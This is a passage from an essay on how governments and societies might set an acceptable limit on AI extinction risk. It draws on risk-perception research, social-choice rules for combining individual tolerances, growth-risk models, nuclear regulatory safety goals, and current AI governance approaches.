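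There may therefore be good reasons to treat extinction as worse than separate deaths, even if most people don't. If so, a government that based its limit directly on public tolerance would ignore those reasons.

### Risks we choose and risks we don't

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer "how safe is safe enough?" by looking at the risks Americans already ran. He compared each activity's deaths per hour of exposure with its benefits, measured by what people spent on it or earned from it. For similar benefits, people seemed to accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, as from involuntary ones, such as living with electric power.

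If the same ratio held for AI, someone who would choose to take a 1% risk for a much longer life might accept only a 1 in 100,000 risk when somebody else imposed it. The ratio is far too rough to use this way, but even a tenth of it would reduce the acceptable risk from 1% to 1 in 10,000. Estimates of the value of a statistical life come mainly from workers who chose dangerous jobs for higher pay, so they may greatly overstate the risk from AI that the same workers would accept if it were imposed on them.

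Starr assumed that people had accepted the risks they lived with. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters to rate the present risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants generally thought present risks were too high. Their ratings of present risk had little relation to their ratings of benefit, but they called higher risks acceptable for activities they considered more beneficial. Starr had therefore partly measured risks that people put up with but would not have chosen.

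The direct answers support one of Starr's ideas, that people will accept more risk for more benefit, but they don't provide a reliable figure for how much less risk people will accept when it is involuntary. Linnerooth-Bayer notes that involuntary dangers also tend to have the other features that worried the laypeople in Slovic's research, so it is hard to tell which feature people object to.

People sometimes want strict rules for voluntary activities too. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in England. Such deaths were rare, and HSE normally reserved licensing for much more dangerous work, such as storing explosives. But the public supported licensing the companies that ran these trips when the government consulted them about it. People may have been willing to let teenagers take risks while expecting a very high standard of care from the companies. Someone could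 similarly accept the dangers of AI and still refuse to trust a careless developer.

Putting society's survival first also has critics. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) report Starr's view that autocracies and military organisations give too much weight to threats to society as a whole, while democracies also weigh the harm to each individual. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety groups of using speculative existential risks and a supposed arms race with China to set risk limits that democratic institutions should decide.

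That is a serious concern when a government asks some citizens to suffer for the nation's survival. It is a weaker reason to tolerate extinction risk, which threatens each citizen's life as well as society. But a government that worried only about extinction could neglect people whom AI is already harming.

### Answering as a consumer or as a citizen

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that people judge differently as consumers and as citizens. He told a class of students about Disney's plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many said they would enjoy going there, but almost all thought the government was wrong to allow it. They were thinking as consumers about their own holidays, and as citizens about what the country should do with its wilderness. Sagoff thought a cost-benefit analysis that added up what the students would pay to ski would leave out their view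 of the policy.

Linnerooth-Bayer gives the example of someone who kills every spider they find at home but would oppose a government programme to exterminate spiders. We would be badly wrong about that person's political views if we inferred them from what they do at home.

A cancer patient might accept a 30% risk of death from an experimental treatment but vote against accepting a 1% risk of human extinction to get the same cure. The patient has the right to risk their own life but may not want to risk everyone else's. People can also tolerate less risk in their own lives than in public policy. Someone may be too frightened to fly but not want the government to close the airports.

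The question "What risk would you accept?" is ambiguous. A pollster could instead ask people whether they would take the risk if it affected only them, and then whether the government should let a company impose it on everybody. The first answer would show how much people value longer lives, which is useful in a growth-risk model, but only the second is about the policy.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, show that Americans already distinguish between themselves and society when they think about AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images:

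| Share who called generative AI | For society | For the average American | For themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely risky | 40% | 32% | 23% |
| Very or extremely beneficial | 22% | 19% | 21% |

People saw much more risk for society than for themselves, but about the same benefit for both. Some of this gap is reasonable. A retired person can worry about unemployment without expecting to lose a job. People may also think they are better than others at spotting false information, just as nearly all drivers think they are better than average.

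Extinction can't produce such a gap, because an AI that kills everyone kills the respondent too. Most people were probably thinking about other dangers, or assuming they would escape. The survey measured how risky people think AI is, not how much risk they would accept. Still, it suggests that people may express less concern when asked about the danger to themselves than when asked about the danger to society, even when the two are identical.

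About 27% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that creating AI is wrong regardless of its potential benefits. If they meant this literally, no personal reward would persuade them to accept any risk from it. But 36% agreed that not creating AI would be irresponsible, given its potential benefits. Both groups were answering as citizens, and neither answer could be inferred from how much they would pay for a chatbot.

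### One release, one year or all time

Even if we know whether a society may accept a risk, we still need to know how many times it may take that risk. This is easy to overlook when using Aaronson's Faust parameter, which is the maximum risk a person finds acceptable.

In *Should GPT exist?*, posted in February 2023, Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those questions have answers. Aaronson's own figure "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. Some readers took this as an estimate of the danger. About two weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that it wasn't, but separately gave a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction.

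Häggström describes the 2% as the risk below which Aaronson wouldn't halt AI development, which is broader than the original bargain. Häggström warned against applying that threshold afresh to each new model because the risk accumulates. If each release has a 2% chance of causing extinction, given that humanity has survived the earlier ones, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

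Even much smaller risks build up:

| Extinction risk each time | Survival after 10 times | After 35 times | After 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 70% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same for each release. If the main uncertainty is whether a particular safety method works, surviving several releases would be evidence that it does, and the next release might be much safer. But if each model is more powerful than the last, the old evidence may not apply, and the risk could rise.

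The benefits may not repeat either. Someone who accepted a 2% risk to learn the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions would have no reason to accept another 2% once they had them. If the answers arrived gradually over 35 releases, a developer who took a 2% risk with each one would be taking the full risk every time for only part of the benefit. Keeping the total risk to 2% would limit each release to an average of about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

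A stated tolerance must specify whether it covers one act, one year or all time. The UK's Health and Safety Executive sets its limit per year, and a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance adds up to about 1% over 50 years. A country can accept this because it would survive the accident and could tighten the rules afterwards. But if people keep taking a fixed yearly risk of extinction, however small, extinction will eventually happen. The total risk can stay below 2% forever only if the yearly risk keeps shrinking, for example if it starts at 1% and halves every year.

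A limit for all time also has to cover all developers combined. If five companies each treated the 2% as their own allowance and used all of it, the total risk would be almost 10%, even though no company had exceeded 2%.

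## How differing tolerances could be combined into one number

A limit on extinction risk has to be a single figure, even if people disagree about what it should be. Suppose five people state the highest total risk they would accept for the same benefits, and they answer 0%, 0.001%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Five ordinary rules turn these answers into five different limits:

| Rule | Limit | People who would accept a risk that high |
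|---|---|---|
| Everyone must agree to proceed | 0% | 5 |
| Four out of five must agree to proceed | 0.001% | 4 |
| Median | 0.1% | 3 |
| Four out of five must agree to stop | 1% | 2 |
| Mean | 2.2% | 1 |

The choice of rule is a moral one because it determines whose view prevails when people disagree. Requiring everyone to agree gives the most cautious person a veto, which Hansson thought would lead to stalemate. The most tolerant person largely determines the mean, since their answer of 10% contributes 2 of its 2.2 percentage points. If that person had said 100%, the mean would have been about 20%, but the median would still have been 0.1%.

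The mean also rewards exaggeration, but only by tolerant people. Someone who wants a limit of 10% can get it by claiming to accept 48.9%. The person who wants 0% can't offset this, because nobody can state a tolerance below zero. Exaggerating doesn't work with the median, since a person above the median can't raise it by giving a higher number.

The geometric mean that forecasters use has the opposite weakness, because a single answer of 0% makes the result zero. If that person meant one in a million, the geometric mean of the five answers would be about 0.04%. A survey that rounds small answers down to zero could therefore accidentally give one respondent a veto.

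### What voters would choose

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that majority voting selects the median under certain conditions. The main one, according to Vlek's *Duncan Black*, is that voters' preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each voter has a favourite limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. If the five people vote between 0.1% and 1%, the three most cautious choose 0.1%, and if they vote between 0.1% and 0.001%, the three most tolerant choose 0.1%. The median beats every other limit in the same way.

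Preferences about AI may not be single-peaked. Imagine three voters choosing between a ban, cautious development and a race:

- One likes a ban best and a race least.
- Another likes cautious development best and a ban least.
- The last likes a race best and cautious development least, because it takes some of the risk and lets another country win anyway.

Two of the three prefer a ban to cautious development, two prefer cautious development to a race, and two prefer a race to a ban. Whatever they choose, a majority would prefer another option, so the result may depend on which two options they compare first.

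A limit would probably come with other terms, such as how long to wait and who shares the benefits, and Black's result doesn't extend to choices that differ in several ways at once. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) shows that, under certain conditions, no alternative can win a 64% majority against the average voter's favourite package. Roughly, opinion has to cluster around one centre instead of splitting into camps. This offers some support for using a mean, but a public divided between people who want a ban and people who want a race wouldn't meet the conditions.

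A supermajority rule favors the default, which is the outcome that applies if the vote fails. If developers need four out of five people to agree before they proceed, the limit is 0.001%. If they may proceed unless four out of five vote to stop them, the limit is 1%, a thousand times higher. Neither default is neutral, because extinction and deaths during a delay are both irreversible.

### Whose answers count

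Extinction would affect about 8 billion people, but the surveys have mostly covered Americans, Australians and Britons. Americans make up about 4% of humanity, so even a perfect survey of them would be weak evidence of what the world would accept.

Giving each country one vote could produce a different answer from giving each person one. Suppose three countries have equal populations. In two of them a narrow majority would accept a 1% risk, and in the third everyone would refuse it. Most of the countries would then accept the risk even though most of the people would refuse it. Unequal populations make the problem worse. China and India have more than a third of the world's people but only two of the 193 votes in the United Nations General Assembly.

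Cost-benefit analysis weights people by what they would pay, which favours the rich. Suppose one person earns $200,000 a year and 99 others earn $2,000 each, and everyone would give up 1% of a year's income to get their way on an AI project. If only the rich person wants the project, there is $2,000 in favour and $1,980 against, so it goes ahead even though the other 99 people oppose it.

In the 1990s, economists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used willingness to pay to value deaths around the world, which made a death in a rich country count for at least ten times as much as one in a poor country. Developing countries objected strongly. A government can avoid this disparity by using one value for everyone, as the US Department of Transportation does within the United States, but then it no longer relies only on what each person would pay.

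Age raises a similar problem. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency tried valuing the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than other lives in an air pollution analysis, but dropped the idea after protests. Treating everyone's stated limit equally also has odd results, because a limit doesn't show how much a person stands to lose.

To see why, let G be what a person gains if AI goes well and L what they lose if it kills everyone, both compared with having no AI. As with the cut-off in a growth-risk model, they should accept a risk p if

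p ≤ G/(G + L).

Suppose AI offers everyone 20 extra years of life and people care only about how long they live. Someone with 10 years left would accept a risk of up to 20/30, or 67%. A child with 70 years left would accept up to 20/90, or 22%. The mean of their limits is 44%. But together they stand to gain 40 years and lose 80, so a planner who adds up years of life would accept only up to 40/120, or 33%. Adding up years gives the child's limit three times the weight of the older person's, because the child would have 90 years to live if AI goes well and the older person would have 30.

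### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

The best-known argument for adding up people's gains and losses comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that the theorem needs only a few assumptions. Each person ranks gambles by their expected utility, and so does the planner. The planner also follows the *Pareto principle*, which means siding with everybody when they all agree. It follows that the planner must rank gambles by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

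W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where U₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is the positive weight it receives, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

For extinction risk, this makes the social limit a weighted average of individual limits. But the theorem doesn't supply the weights. Different positive weights for the five people above can produce any limit between 0% and 10%, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the limit should be 0.1% or 2.2%.

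Harsanyi wanted to give everyone equal weight. As Mongin and Pivato point out, none of his assumptions justifies this, because people's choices between gambles don't reveal how strongly one person feels compared with another. Someone who gains 1 unit of utility from a good outcome and loses 99 from a bad one makes the same choices as someone who gains 100 and loses 9,900. The economist Amartya Sen also objected that a utility inferred from gambles may reflect a person's attitude to risk instead of their wellbeing.

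One solution is *relative utilitarianism*, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them up. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) combines this with averaging people's beliefs. If extinction is set to 0 and success to 1, everyone has the same total stake, and the social limit is the mean of their individual limits. This makes the mean easier to justify than it first seemed. But rescaling gives the child with 70 years left the same stake as someone with 10.

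### When people agree for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. When they don't, even unanimous agreement can be misleading.

Suppose Ann and Ben both want an AI project to go ahead:

- Ann thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1%. She has a gain of 1 and a loss of 99, so her limit is 1%.
- Ben thinks the chance is 20%. He has a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, so his limit is 25%.

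Each person thinks the risk is below their own limit, so everyone wants the project. But their average estimate of the risk is 10.05%, and their average gain of 1 and average loss of 51 give a joint limit of 1/52, or 1.9%. A planner who used these averages would stop the project.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, because people share a preference but not the reasons for it. In Mongin's example, a poor country considers building a bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour. Some of its people hate the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it, while others treasure that way of life and expect it to survive. Both groups want the bridge, but they can't both be right about its effects. Mongin concludes that their agreement gives an outside organisation no reason to build it.

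Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so each is willing to fight if his chance of dying is below one in six. Each also believes he is at least 85% likely to win, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. Gilboa and his co-authors claim only that society shouldn't treat the agreement as a reason to approve of the duel, not that the duel should be stopped.

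Ann and Ben's case is less clear-cut. The duellists can't both be right about their chances, whereas if Ann is right about AI, the project is good for both of them. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that separates the two cases. A plan passes if some single set of beliefs would make everyone want it. The duel fails, but the AI project passes, since Ann and Ben would both accept any risk up to 1%. This seems too lenient for extinction, because Ben thinks the risk is at least 20 times higher than that.

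The planner's decision to stop the project also depends on how the planner does the averaging. A geometric average of Ann's and Ben's beliefs, adjusted so that the chances of disaster and success add up to 100%, is about 1.6%. And the 1.9% limit assumes that one unit of utility means the same amount of wellbeing for Ann as for Ben. If the planner rescales their utilities from 0 to 1 instead, the joint limit is the mean of 1% and 25%, or 13%. The possible decisions are:

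| Combined belief | Utilities as stated (limit 1.9%) | Utilities rescaled (limit 13%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, 10.05% | stop | proceed |
| Geometric average, 1.6% | proceed | proceed |

Only one of the four combinations rules out the project, and even that one would allow it if the planner gave Ann's forecast more than about 91% of the weight. So the example shows that Ann and Ben's agreement isn't enough to decide whether the project should proceed, without showing that the project is a mistake.

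A vote by Ann and Ben could still be legitimate. Mongin separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, which concerns what people decide rather than why they prefer it. He notes that spurious majorities are common in the history of democracies, but doubts that they call democracy itself into question. They are a bigger problem for the welfare argument, which treats people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them.

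### Why a planner can't respect every agreement

Two people who disagree about a probability can nearly always find a bet that both want to make, since each expects to profit. But the bet only moves money between them. If it costs something to arrange, a planner who uses a single estimate of the probability and values each person's money equally will judge that it leaves them worse off in total, and so can't endorse it even though both want it.

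This is the basic reason Harsanyi's theorem fails when beliefs differ. Mongin and Pivato describe the result for two people who have different values but agree about at least one choice. If both people and the planner maximise expected utility, the planner can respect all the agreements between the two people only if they assign the same probability to every event. Hylland and Zeckhauser had already shown in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs* (1979) that a group must take its beliefs from one person if it combines beliefs and values separately and always respects agreement. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds a similar problem even when the planner can take people's beliefs into account more flexibly.

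The 2004 paper on the duel offers a solution. If the planner has to respect agreement only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes, the planner can average both beliefs and utilities. The planner's approach to Ann and Ben follows this pattern, although the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

But even agreement on probabilities can mislead. Suppose an AI system will cause a disaster if and only if two safeguards both fail. One inspector discovers that safeguard A has failed, and another discovers that safeguard B has failed. Each assumes that the safeguard they haven't checked has a 1% chance of failing, so both report a 1% risk. The average is 1%, but disaster is certain. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this problem, which Mongin and Pivato call "complementary ignorance".

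The inspectors would discover the danger if they compared notes, and so would a planner who asked which safeguards each inspector thinks have failed. One inspector is sure that A has failed and the other is sure that B has, so the only possibility neither has ruled out is that both have failed. A geometric average of their full beliefs gives this answer, but no average of their two overall risk estimates does.

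*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that people who share a whole range of estimates may still agree spuriously, because people with different values can judge a plan by different figures within that range.

### A planner who fears that everyone is wrong

In *Robust Social Planning*, Mudekereza (2025) considers a planner who worries that everybody's beliefs are mistaken. The paper opens with the question of how a policymaker should regulate AI when experts disagree, and cites Jones on the danger of extinction. But it doesn't calculate an acceptable AI risk, and its applications are medical treatment, asset pricing and macroeconomics. The abstract of the revised version, *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, mentions only treatment choice and macroeconomics.

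The main result still matters for anyone who wants to average forecasts of AI risk. Under Mudekereza's assumptions, the planner adopts one person's belief instead of a mixture, which the planner regards as a statistical artefact with less evidence behind it than the beliefs that went into it. For Ann and Ben, the planner would use either 0.1% or 20%, but not the average of 10.05%, which neither of them believes.

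The choice between the two forecasts would then determine whether the risk was acceptable, since 0.1% is below the joint limit of 1.9% and 20% is far above it. In Mudekereza's model, the planner picks the belief under which the best available policy yields the most welfare. If the only policies are to proceed or to stop, this can favour Ann's forecast simply because it is more optimistic, which would be a strange way to guard against extinction. A planner with a strong enough fear of error would still stop the project, even after choosing Ann's forecast.

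Mudekereza finds that averaging becomes possible again if people have different values and consider some of the same beliefs plausible. The planner then gives more weight to people who consider a narrower range of beliefs plausible. This weighting makes sense if confidence comes from knowledge, but confident people disagree widely about AI.

### What a survey would have to record

Asking people whether AI development should continue would hide the difference between Ann and Ben, because both would say yes. A survey should therefore ask people how large they think the risk is and, separately, the largest risk they would accept. It should also ask what benefits they expect and how likely they think those benefits are. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether two people who both answered 1% expect the same things from AI. One might expect it to spread democracy and the other might expect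 it to destroy democracy.

To compare different weightings, researchers would need each person's country, age and income, from a sample that covers the whole world. They would also need to know how people rank limits other than their favourite, since the median may not win a vote if some people would rather have a ban or a race than anything in between. The survey should ask anyone who answers 0% whether they would accept a risk of one in a million, and it should record the exact answers of the most tolerant people, because those answers largely determine the mean.

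Researchers can't determine from a survey how Ann's loss of 99 compares with Ben's loss of 3. They can ask how many years of life or how much income each person would give up, but somebody still has to decide whether a year or a dollar counts equally for everyone. Researchers should make that decision, and choose the rule for combining the answers, before they see any results. Otherwise an official who already had a limit in mind could pick a rule that produced it.

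## What a stated tolerance may do in a policy model

Suppose researchers run an excellent survey, choose a rule for combining the answers in advance, and arrive at a limit of 1% in return for a named benefit. An official who is using a growth-risk model could then do any of the following with the figure:

- use it as a check on whether people would recognise the model's conclusions as ones they could accept
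- use it as data for setting a parameter, such as the curvature of utility, γ
- use it as a ceiling, so that the model recommends the best policy among those with a risk under 1%
- let it make the decision, so that AI development goes ahead below 1% and stops above it.

Each use gives the public's answer more authority than the one before, so each needs a stronger justification.

### Evidence about people, or a decision by them

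If a homeowner turns down $2 million for a house with a market price of $1 million, an economist may take this as evidence that the house is worth more than $2 million to the owner, but will reconsider after learning that the owner misread the offer or hates the buyer. The buyer has to accept the refusal either way, because the house belongs to the owner.

An official can treat a stated tolerance both as evidence of people's welfare and as an exercise of their authority. As evidence, it helps the official estimate how much better off AI would make people, but it is only as good as the survey's wording and people's understanding of the question. As an exercise of authority, it counts because people are entitled to a say in the risks they run. Their reasons then matter much less, but the procedure matters more. The official would need to know who took part, whether they knew their answers would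 have consequences, and whether they could change their minds later.

A stated tolerance used as a check or a parameter has to be evidence of welfare, while one used as a ceiling or a decision has to carry authority, and the same answer can meet one requirement but not the other. The responses of Australians in Noetel's survey may be some evidence of what people want, but nobody authorised those Australians to bind the other 8 billion people at risk. A referendum would have more authority, but a vote against a risky AI project would be a poor measure of how much voters value a longer life.

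### Would people recognise the conclusion?

Jones used his own risk tolerance as a check when he rejected log utility because it would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, which he would never take. An official could run the same check using the stated tolerances of a few hundred people.

The check works best when people see several conclusions that follow from the same assumptions. For example, at a curvature of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner has a limit of 0.28%, which may sound cautious, but would also accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as it did so at least 196 years after taking over. At a curvature of 1, the minimum is 42 years.

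The 0.28% and the 196 years express the same judgement. At a 3% discount rate, wellbeing 196 years from now counts for 0.28% as much as wellbeing today, so certain extinction then is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of extinction now. Someone who finds the small probability reasonable but the date appalling disagrees with how the model discounts future people's wellbeing. They might never have noticed this disagreement if a pollster had asked only about the probability.

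Officials should also show people conclusions that make caution look expensive, because testing only the conclusions that officials already dislike isn't a real check. At a curvature of 1, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would permanently give up 87.5% of all consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Most people, including many who want a very strict limit on risk, would refuse to live on an eighth of their income.

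When people reject a conclusion, the official has to find out whether the model is missing something or the people have made a mistake. Misleading wording and insensitivity to small probabilities also affect this check, but they do limited damage because a failed check is only a reason to investigate further. The official doesn't need a sample of the whole world or a rule for combining the answers, and nobody has to claim that respondents consented to anything.

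### What a 1% limit implies about a longer life

Using the answer to set a parameter is riskier. In Jones's model the cut-off risk is 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is the value of the future without AI and U₁ its value with a safe AI. If 1% is the cut-off, then

U₁/U₀ = 1/(1 − 0.01) = 1/0.99 ≈ 1.01,

and a safe AI would make the future only about 1% better.

This could be right if the only benefit were faster growth. With 10% growth and no medical gains, Jones's model gives a cut-off of 1% when γ is about 4. That is twice the highest value Growiec and Prettner consider, but it isn't absurd.

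The Australian survey offered much more, though: 20 extra years of life and a solution to climate change. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% improvement is worth about five months of life. If the 1% measured welfare, that person would value the entire offer at only about five months.

No value of γ avoids this conclusion, because γ has little effect on the value of extra years. If AI raises life expectancy from 100 years to 120 in Jones's model, the cut-off is at least 8.3%, however high γ is. An official therefore could not fit the model to a 1% answer by raising γ.

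A likelier explanation is that many respondents wanted the 20 years but objected to anyone gambling with everybody's lives to get them. We can add this objection to the model as an extra loss, W, which counts only if the gamble fails. Going ahead is then acceptable if

(1 − δ)U₁ − δW ≥ U₀,

where δ is the chance of extinction. If U₀ is 1, a limit of 1% fits a person with U₁ = 1.01 and W = 0, who hardly cares about the extra years. It fits equally well a person with U₁ = 1.5 and W = 48.5, who values the extra years in full but thinks that imposing extinction on everyone would be nearly 50 times as bad as losing the rest of their own life. W could also stand for concern about children or later generations. A single survey answer can't reveal both U₁ and W, and someone who thinks the gamble violates a right may not have put a price on it at all.

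Confusing the two would also lead to mistakes in other areas of policy. A health ministry that used the figure of 1.01 would conclude that medical research that added 20 years to people's lives was barely worth funding.

Researchers could tell the explanations apart by changing the question. If the answers measure welfare, offering 40 extra years instead of 20 should raise the limit from 1% to about 2%, and it shouldn't matter who takes the risk or whether people voted for it. If people object to having the risk imposed, a fair vote might raise their limit, and the extra 20 years might make little difference.

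Growiec and Prettner recognise that society may be more averse to extinction than individuals are to their own deaths, and suggest that any extra aversion would act like a higher discount rate. But for a one-off risk, a higher discount rate can make more risk acceptable. At a curvature of 1.5 and 30% growth, raising the rate from 1% to 3% raises their limit on acceptable risk from 0.22% to 0.28%. Their model therefore doesn't represent the public's objection well either.

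Even an answer that measured welfare perfectly would not give a value of γ that economists could use in every model. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, with their usual growth and discount rates, a 1% limit corresponds to a γ of about 1.4, compared with 4 in Jones's model. The values differ mainly because the models assume different levels of consumption at which life stops being worth living. Using 1.4 in Jones's model would raise the limit to about 12%, while using 4 in Growiec and Prettner's formula would lower it to less than one in a hundred trillion.

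Survey answers can still be useful data if researchers ask about a risk that falls only on the respondent, confirm that the answers rise with the benefit, use them alongside evidence from wages and spending, and fit γ separately in each model. The Australian question meets none of these conditions, and it wasn't designed for this purpose.

### A ceiling, with the model underneath

An official who uses the 1% as a ceiling doesn't need to know why people refused a higher risk. The official still uses the model to weigh costs and benefits, but the acceptable risk can't exceed 1%. With 10% growth and a γ of 2, the ceiling would lower Jones's acceptable risk from 4.9% to 1%. It would leave Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% unchanged, because the public's willingness to accept 1% is no reason to take a bigger risk than the benefits justify.

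A ceiling therefore protects people if a model underrates their objections, without forcing anyone to take a risk because a survey showed high tolerance. This is why it best fits the democratic argument. It also partly answers the objection about consent, though not for people whose own limit is below the ceiling.

A ceiling on risk isn't neutral, either. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, risks up to 29% are acceptable if AI would halve the death rate, and a 1% ceiling would rule out nearly all of them. Like defenders of a veto, supporters of the ceiling have to rely on the distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them.

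A legislature could adopt a ceiling after a public debate that included the survey as part of the evidence, but a survey can't itself give a ceiling the authority it needs. Because risks accumulate, legislators would have to specify which systems and what period the 1% covered. They could also reasonably choose a lower figure for the sake of later generations and people in other countries.

A plain ceiling would also give a developer whose system carried a 0.9% risk no reason to make it safer, even if a cheap precaution would cut the risk to 0.1%. At $10 million a life, that cut would be worth $80,000 to each American, or about $27 trillion in total. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains that regulators in other industries deal with this by adding a second rule. Companies must keep reducing a risk that is already under the ceiling until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate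 to the benefit, or until the risk falls below a second, much lower limit.

### Why the figure shouldn't decide by itself

If a government used the 1% tolerance as its only test, it would ignore most of what it would want to know. It would let AI development go ahead whenever the estimated risk was 0.9%, even if waiting two years would reduce the risk to 0.1%, and even if the promised benefit had turned out to be much smaller than the one in the survey.

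It would also be open to every objection from the earlier sections. People who refused the risk would lose the protection of a model that might have recommended less risk, and people willing to take more would lose the benefits. The choice between the median and the mean could by itself determine whether humanity took the risk.

Using a stated tolerance this way would be legitimate only if people had weighed a particular project's risks, benefits and alternatives and decided on it, knowing their answer would be binding. They would then be voting on the project itself, and a number they had given earlier in answer to a hypothetical question would add nothing to the vote's authority.

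In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI similarly recommend that risk limits in general should inform decisions but not determine them, mainly because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. For example, crossing a limit might oblige a company to notify its regulator or pay for more tests.

### How a nuclear regulator chose its numbers

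The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to answer "how safe is safe enough?" without a poll. In 1954, Congress had told the NRC's predecessor to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, without defining the phrase. For two decades, regulators judged reactors by whether they could withstand certain hypothetical accidents. They did not state the remaining risk, which nobody had a method for calculating until 1975.

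The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor made the gap hard to ignore. The next year, a committee of expert advisers sent the NRC a trial set of limits. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, calls setting such criteria "predominantly social and political", although technical experts made the first attempt.

The advisers based their numbers on risks that the public already lived with. They estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For a nuclear plant, they proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, and a goal of fewer than two. They also gave slightly more weight to one accident that killed many people than to many accidents that killed one or two.

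The NRC published a proposal in 1982, held public meetings and took written comments. It then tried out a revised version for two years before adopting its final goals in 1986. The numerical goals have the same form:

- A nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- The risk of fatal cancer from a plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

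Americans had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal allowed about 1 in 2 million.

People could challenge the numbers and the reasoning behind them through public comment, but the NRC didn't calculate the goals from what people said they would tolerate. If it had, the goals might have been very different. Slovic's participants had ranked nuclear power as the top danger, and many opponents would presumably have said they would tolerate no risk. The goals were legitimate because an agency with a mandate from Congress set them in public and explained them. The NRC notes that the 1986 policy statement was not a regulation, though it influenced later rules, including the guidelines for deciding when existing plants needed safety improvements.

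Applying the accident goal to AI would allow each person about a 1 in 27,000 chance of death over 75 years, roughly 270 times stricter than a 1% limit. But the NRC was comparing nuclear power with coal, and nothing else could provide what AI might. Other industries don't offer a clear precedent for disasters either. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year, often because they copied the figure from one another. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, however, Koessler and colleagues report limits that differ by a factor of 100,000, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

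### Who sets the limits for AI

For now, it is mostly the companies that decide how much AI risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West object to this, citing Starr's view that in a democracy the technologist's job is only to measure the risk.

The companies rarely express their limits as risks. Most use *capability thresholds*, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Testing whether a model can do this is much easier than estimating how many people will die as a result. But whoever sets the threshold makes an unstated judgement that the risk from a model just below it is acceptable.

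Koessler and colleagues want to make that judgement explicit. Under their proposal, a company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and require safeguards for models at or above that level. They encourage companies to start experimenting with this approach, but think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit. A regulator could use the public's stated tolerance as evidence when setting it.

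The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested limiting extinction risk to about 1 in 100 million a year. Over 75 years that adds up to less than one in a million, which is about 13,000 times stricter than a 1% limit. Russell's figure is much closer to the standards for nuclear plants and aircraft than to anything economists have derived from the benefits of AI.

The European Union requires companies to have a limit but largely leaves them to set it. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, was drafted by independent experts who consulted companies, academics and campaigners. A company that signs the safety chapter must define its own criteria for when a large-scale risk is acceptable, justify them, and go ahead only if its model meets them. The European Commission's AI Office can question the criteria. This is better than a company setting limits in private,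 but the code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe for all companies.

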